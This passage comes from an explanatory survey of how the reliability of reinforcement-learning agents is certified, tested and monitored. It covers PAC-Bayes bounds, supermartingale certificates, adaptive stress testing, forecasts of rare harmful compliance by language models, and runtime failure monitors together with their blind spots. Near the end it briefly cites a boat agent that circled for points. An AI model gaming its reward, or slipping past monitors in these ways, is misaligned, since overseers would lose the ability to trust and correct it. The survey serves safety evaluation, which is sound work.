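| Bootstrap | Short episodes | Approximate, and repeats the whole evaluation many times |
| Linear Q-functions | Independent episodes, suitable features | Unreliable if the features do not fit |
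| *CoinDICE* | Independent logged steps, large sample | Leaves out the error from an imperfect function class |
| Range of plausible Q-functions | True Q-function lies in a chosen set of smooth functions | Can miss the true return if that assumption is false |

None of these intervals accounts for changes in the environment after the log ends. They can also fail if the people who made the logged decisions relied on information they did not record. Steier advises against deploying a policy that the data cover poorly until more data are available.

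### PAC-Bayes certificates

A PAC-Bayes bound allows a developer to choose a policy using some data and certify it with the same data. It applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single one. The developer fixes a prior distribution μ in advance and picks a posterior distribution ρ after seeing the data. If the loss is the negative of the return, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

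average true loss ≤ average measured loss + (1/c)·(KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ)

for every choice of ρ. Here c is a positive number fixed in advance, and Ψ reflects how far measured losses can stray from true ones under the prior. KL(ρ‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

The KL term accounts for choosing a policy after seeing the results. If the prior gives 20 policies equal weight and the developer picks one, KL is ln 20, or about 3. In the earlier example of testing 20 policies, the same ln 20 raised the number of clean trials needed from 300 to 600. For neural networks, the prior and posterior are usually normal distributions over the weights, and KL grows as training moves the weights away from their prior values.

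Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a version for agents, whose data are not independent from step to step. For long episodes and rewards between 0 and R, it becomes

true return ≥ estimated return − R·√( τ·(KL + ln(√2/δ)) / (n(1 − γ²)) ),

where n is the number of episodes and both returns are discounted averages over the posterior. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's situation no longer depends on where it started. In earlier bounds of this type, the amount of data required grew like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. In the new bound it grows like 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

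Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into SAC to provide certificates during training. Every 20,000 steps, their algorithm, PB-SAC, collects 100 episodes of 500 steps, adjusts the posterior to raise the certified return, and recalculates the certificate. They tested it on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. PB-SAC performed about as well as SAC, and the certified return generally rose as the policy improved. They judged that the certificate for HalfCheetah became informative within 100,000 steps.

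With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and all 100 episodes used for the certificate, the amount subtracted is about 0.71·R·√(τ(KL + 2.65)). If τ is 100 and KL is 10, this is about 25R, while the highest possible discounted return is 100R. If τ is 1,000 and KL is still 10, it is about 80R, so the certificate can guarantee a return of at most about 20R.

Zitouni and colleagues plot the certified return next to the return estimated from the same kind of episodes. The gap between the two curves is the amount the formula subtracts, so it doesn't show how close the certified return is to the true return. Measuring that would require running the finished policies for many new episodes.

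Fresh episodes would also provide a simpler certificate that needs neither τ nor KL. For 100 independent episodes of one frozen policy, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts a lower limit on the policy's expected return about 11R below the observed average, at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes is more useful when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

The proof may also have a gap. PB-SAC collects episodes with the average policy and uses importance weights to evaluate the other policies in the posterior. The proof assumes that changing a late step barely affects the estimate, because discounting shrinks late rewards. But an episode's weight multiplies all its rewards, so a different last action can change how much the whole episode counts. The assumption is reasonable only if the weights barely vary.

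PB-SAC also has to estimate the mixing time. An overestimate only loosens the certificate, but an underestimate can make it false. Even if every assumption holds, each certificate has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. A run of one million steps produces 50 certificates, so up to five could be wrong on average. The certificates also apply only to the environment that produced the episodes.

### Bounds on the difference between training and use

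Another approach is to bound how much return a policy loses when conditions change. Many such bounds start from the performance difference lemma. For two policies π and π′ in the same environment,

J(π) − J(π′) = (average advantage of π's actions over π′) / (1 − γ),

where the average covers the states that π visits, with earlier steps counting more.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to simulated walking robots that train with a safety controller. The controller takes over whenever a robot leaves a region the designers consider safe. The training return therefore reflects both the learned policy and the controller, but a developer may want to know how the policy would perform alone.

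Inside the safe region, the two setups choose actions in the same way, so the average advantage there is zero. Outside it, if rewards lie between −r and r, the advantage is at most 2r/(1 − γ), the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Suppose the learned policy alone would spend a share β of its discounted time outside the region. The lemma then gives

difference in return ≤ 2r·β / (1 − γ)².

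With r = 10 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of β is 200,000. Returns can differ by at most 2,000 anyway, so the bound is informative only if β is below 1%. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 50 requires β to be at most 0.025%, or one step in 4,000. Nobody can observe β during training, because the controller steps in as soon as the robot leaves the region, so measuring it requires running the robot without that protection.

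The bound is loose because it assumes the agent could lose all its reward at any step outside the region, whereas a robot that leans too far can often recover. Daneshmand and colleagues use the formula to explain why enlarging the safe region during training should help, and do not rely on its numerical value. Their method led to 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than PPO on three simulated robots. They expect the controller to stay active in use, which would make the training return the relevant one, but that return depends on the controller working as well as it did in training. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall.

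A change in the environment itself is harder to cover. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much value an agent loses in each state by taking its own action instead of the best one, and add up these losses over an episode. They prove that the totals in training and in use differ by at most

2L·T·W₀ + 2L(L′ + 1)·T²·W + terms that do not depend on the shift.

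W₀ is the distance between the distributions of starting states in training and in deployment, and W is the corresponding distance for the transitions. Both are Wasserstein distances, meaning the average distance you have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how sharply values can differ between nearby states, and L′ limits how strongly a change in the transitions affects where the agent ends up.

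If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has 100 steps, the total loss cannot exceed 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050. With L and L′ both equal to 1, the transition term is 40,000·W, so a shift of 0.13 is enough to make the bound vacuous.

Another term, 2L″·T·√(2 ln A), is a problem even without a shift, and it does not shrink with more training. Here A is the number of actions, and L″ limits how much a change of policy can affect the values of the states the agent meets. For 100 steps and six actions, the term is 379·L″, which exceeds 5,050 once L″ is above about 13. L″ could easily be that large, since values can differ by up to 100 in such a task.

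Qian and colleagues tested the theory with DQN in Taxi, which has 500 states, and Cliff Walking, which has 48. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but not during use. As the theory suggests, the gap between training and use grew with the share of random actions. Penalizing large weights reduced the gap, but a stronger penalty did not always reduce it more. In Taxi, the average gap over five runs was 35 without a penalty, 15 with the strongest penalty, 27 with one a hundred times weaker, and 16 with the weakest. These experiments test whether the gap changes in the predicted direction, but not how close the bound is to the actual gap.

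### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover every state the model allows, including states no test has reached. One common tool is a supermartingale certificate, a function that gives each state a number whose expected value falls, or at least does not rise, as the agent acts.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a robot that starts 10 metres from its target and stops once it is within 1 metre. (The original has no units.) Each step takes it 0.01 metres forwards with a probability of 75%, or 0.01 metres backwards with a probability of 25%. Let f be the distance to the target. Its expected change is

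−0.01 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = −0.005 metres per step.

The distance cannot keep falling by this amount on average and stay above 1 metre forever, so the robot reaches its target with probability 1. It takes 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps on average. The proof only requires showing that one inequality about a single step holds at every distance above 1 metre.

A barrier function, f, can be used to prove safety in a similar way. Suppose f is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average. If f starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%, however long the agent runs. Repeated trials could support the same figure only for episodes no longer than those tested.

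The difficult part is finding f and checking it in every state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that existing methods rely on constrained optimisation, which scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. Some methods divide the state space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 cells per coordinate, two coordinates give 10,000 cells and ten give 10²⁰.

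Abate and colleagues propose using a value function, which many agents learn anyway. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step once it has reached its goal and stays there. If V is the value of the policy, they prove that under certain conditions

f(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate. Take the policy "always move down" in the five-cell game, with γ = 0.9 and the bottom cell as the goal. The goal is worth 10, and cells 3, 2 and 1 are worth 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The certificate is therefore 2.71 in cell 1, 1.9 in cell 2, 1 in cell 3 and 0 at the goal, so it falls with every move.

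The theorem assumes that the policy reaches its goal, so a value function is only a candidate until someone has checked the inequality in every state. A neural network only estimates V, and a small error could make the inequality fail in some states. Abate and colleagues avoided this problem by solving for the exact values in a small grid world with random outcomes, and a separate verification program confirmed the results. The theorem covers continuous spaces, but the experiments do not show that the method works in them.

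Even a complete proof applies only to the model of the environment it assumes. Giacobbe and colleagues add a slope between 3 and 7 metres from the target that makes the robot slip more often. If the chance of slipping rises by 10 percentage points at the steepest point, the robot still advances there by an average of 0.003 metres per step. The original certificate, which requires an average advance of 0.005 metres per step, no longer holds, but a weaker one requiring 0.003 would. If the chance rises by 50 points, the robot slips back more often than it advances for 2 metres of the slope. In theory it still reaches the target eventually, but only after more than 10⁴⁰ steps on average.

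Giacobbe and colleagues propose detecting such changes with a monitor that places imaginary bets against the certificate while the agent is in use. The monitor's wealth starts at 1 and grows when f falls by less than the certificate requires. As long as the certificate is valid, this wealth cannot grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most 5%.

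For the hill robot, one bet multiplies wealth by 1.375 after each slip and by 0.875 after each forward step. If the chance of slipping rises from 25% to 50%, wealth typically takes about 32 steps to reach 20 and trigger the alarm. The alarm comes only after the robot has met the new conditions, and it does not provide a new certificate.

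## How can rare failures be found before or during use?

Random testing spends most episodes on situations the agent handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for just under 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not show which of those was safest.

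### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from a starting situation x. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from data already collected during training, when earlier versions of the agent failed far more often. The network also received information about each version, such as how far its training had progressed.

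The predictions don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. If an early version of the agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one in every situation, its failures still show which situations are the most dangerous. The search draws many random starting situations, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, across five agents per task.

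| Task and failure | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid, falling | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which replayed situations where the agent had failed during training, typically took 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle those situations.

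### From failures found to a failure rate

A guided search runs into failures more often than ordinary use would, so its raw results exaggerate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. They accept each randomly drawn start with probability √f(x), and count a failure from that start as

(average of √f over ordinary starts) / √f(x).

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and lead to failure 1% of the time, while the rest lead to failure once in a million. The true failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. With a perfect predictor, √f, the square root of the predicted failure probability, is 0.1 for hard starts and 0.001 for the others, so about half of the accepted tests begin from hard starts. In 10,000 tests, the agent fails about 50 times. Counting each failure as about 0.02 corrects for the extra hard starts and gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 10,000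 random tests, the agent would fail about once.

The weighted method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The estimate is correct on average even with a poor predictor, as long as f is never zero where failure is possible. But a poor predictor can make most individual estimates too low. In the example, a failure from an "easy" start counts 100 times as much as one from a hard start. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as easy, the test will seldom try it and will usually miss the failure. Running random tests alongside the guided ones gives some protection and at most doubles the amount of testing.

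The method also assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, and it can test only situations that the tester can sample. KataGo's weakness appeared in positions that self-play hardly ever produced, so sampling from self-play would probably have missed it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend more on what happens during an episode than on how it starts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. A second agent controls disturbances such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end of the episode, its reward is zero or more if the system failed and −d if it did not, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

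Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of swerving in any given second. A crash that takes one swerve scores about ln 0.01, or −4.6, and a crash that takes two scores about −9.2, so the search ranks the first higher. The scale of d matters because a near miss that scored −1 would score higher than both crashes.

Lee and colleagues used a computer search for near-collisions to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found a near-collision, with aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically, in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters.

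The encounters began in dangerous positions, and many of the near-collisions required manoeuvres that pilots rarely make, so these results do not estimate the failure rate. Some encounters did expose a design problem. In several with three aircraft, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate. The developers already knew this could happen.

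The method can also compare two systems. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 10 starting positions from which ACAS X allowed a near-collision that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. With the roles reversed, it found 22.

Later papers apply adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds failures that are more likely to occur, and finds them more efficiently, than the tree search used for ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) applies it to detailed driving simulators. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds experts' knowledge of which states are critical.

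### Forecasting from the worst cases seen in testing

A system in use may run so many more times than in testing that a behaviour absent from every test still appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this risk for language models. A model that almost always refuses a harmful request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call this probability, p, the request's elicitation probability, and convert it to a score,

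ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then assume that for the highest scores,

ln(share of requests that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

In effect, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 requests should have a p of about 1.7%.

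To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so most of these large errors involved tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

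In a smaller test using complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5. None of the tests included a distribution shift, so the method could underestimate the risk from attackers who change their requests in response to the model.

### Does reliability improve with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics.

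| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and use of resources |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and how close it is to the outcomes (Brier score) |
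| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that solves each task in 80% of its runs has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1, and its failures are much easier to plan around.

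Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They found that accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall score averages three dimensions of reliability but leaves out safety, because a good average could hide rare but serious violations.

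The gap between the two trends depends partly on the scale. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 more than halves the distance to a perfect score. Across the 15 agents, the more accurate ones also tend to be more reliable (rank correlation of about 0.88). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that reliability can lag behind accuracy even if it isn't improving slowly in absolute terms.

However, some of the improvement in reliability may reflect higher accuracy, because the overall score uses the Brier score for predictability. An agent that always outputs 90% confidence would score 0.43 if it were right 30% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, although its confidence would not help predict which tasks it will fail in either case.

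Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, is a better test of that knowledge. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. An agent's confidence is therefore a weak warning of failure.

### Monitors that run beside the agent

A separate monitor can calculate a warning score at each step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A person or a simpler controller can then take over.

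Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past runs. In its simplest form, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the developer records the highest score in each successful run. With 19 such runs, the largest recorded score can serve as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

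This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee also requires the calibration runs and the runs in use to be independent samples from the same distribution. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, but treats its error rate as approximate because it omits a small-sample correction.

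*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the alarm threshold at the level that 90% of calibration runs stay below, which allows false alarms in roughly 10% of similar runs. When failures are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct ones. For example, if one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor catches 90% of failures, 1,000 runs produce about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones. The paper also warns against judging monitors by speed alone, since a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run detects failures immediately.

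The warning score can measure how unfamiliar the situation is. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) does this with only two statistics, the average of the observations over an episode and their similarity to a summary of the training data. Its detector was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives and needed about 1/600 of the computation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists sensor faults, disturbances and slow changes in the environment among the conditions that such detectors should catch. These detectors miss failures that happen in familiar conditions. For example, they would not have detected the boat that circled for points, because it behaved in use just as it had in training.

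Another common score is the disagreement between several networks trained separately on the same task. If three networks value an action at 9, 10 and 11, the standard deviation is 0.8. If they value it at 2, 10 and 18, it is 6.5, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the value. The normal level of disagreement varies between tasks, so *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put the scores on a common scale.

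Disagreement can also come from randomness in the environment, which more training would not remove. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates this randomness from missing knowledge by training each network to predict the whole distribution of returns. If every network predicts that returns of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the outcome is uncertain but the networks agree, so there is no sign of missing knowledge.

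This kind of monitor gives no warning when all the networks make the same mistake. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement between networks that predict what happens next had a correlation of 0.678 with their actual errors when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027. Disagreement therefore barely tracked error in the unfamiliar situations where a monitor would be most useful. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports a related problem with using disagreement as a training signal. For one type of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the agent received an almost uniformly positive reward.

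### Warnings and certificates

A search can find failures in a simulator, but finding none does not prove that none exist. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A formal certificate could rule out failures in every case its model covers, but such proofs often require a simplified model of a complex system. A monitor is also needed to detect when conditions in use no longer match the certificate's assumptions.

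Developers can combine a certificate with a monitor. Suppose the certificate limits failures to one in 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches 80% of failures in time to prevent harm. A million runs would then lead to at most 20 harmful failures on average, instead of 100. The 80% is hard to measure, however, because that requires a good sample of failures, which are rare. A guided search can find more failures, but a monitor that catches those may still miss the kinds that the search did not find.
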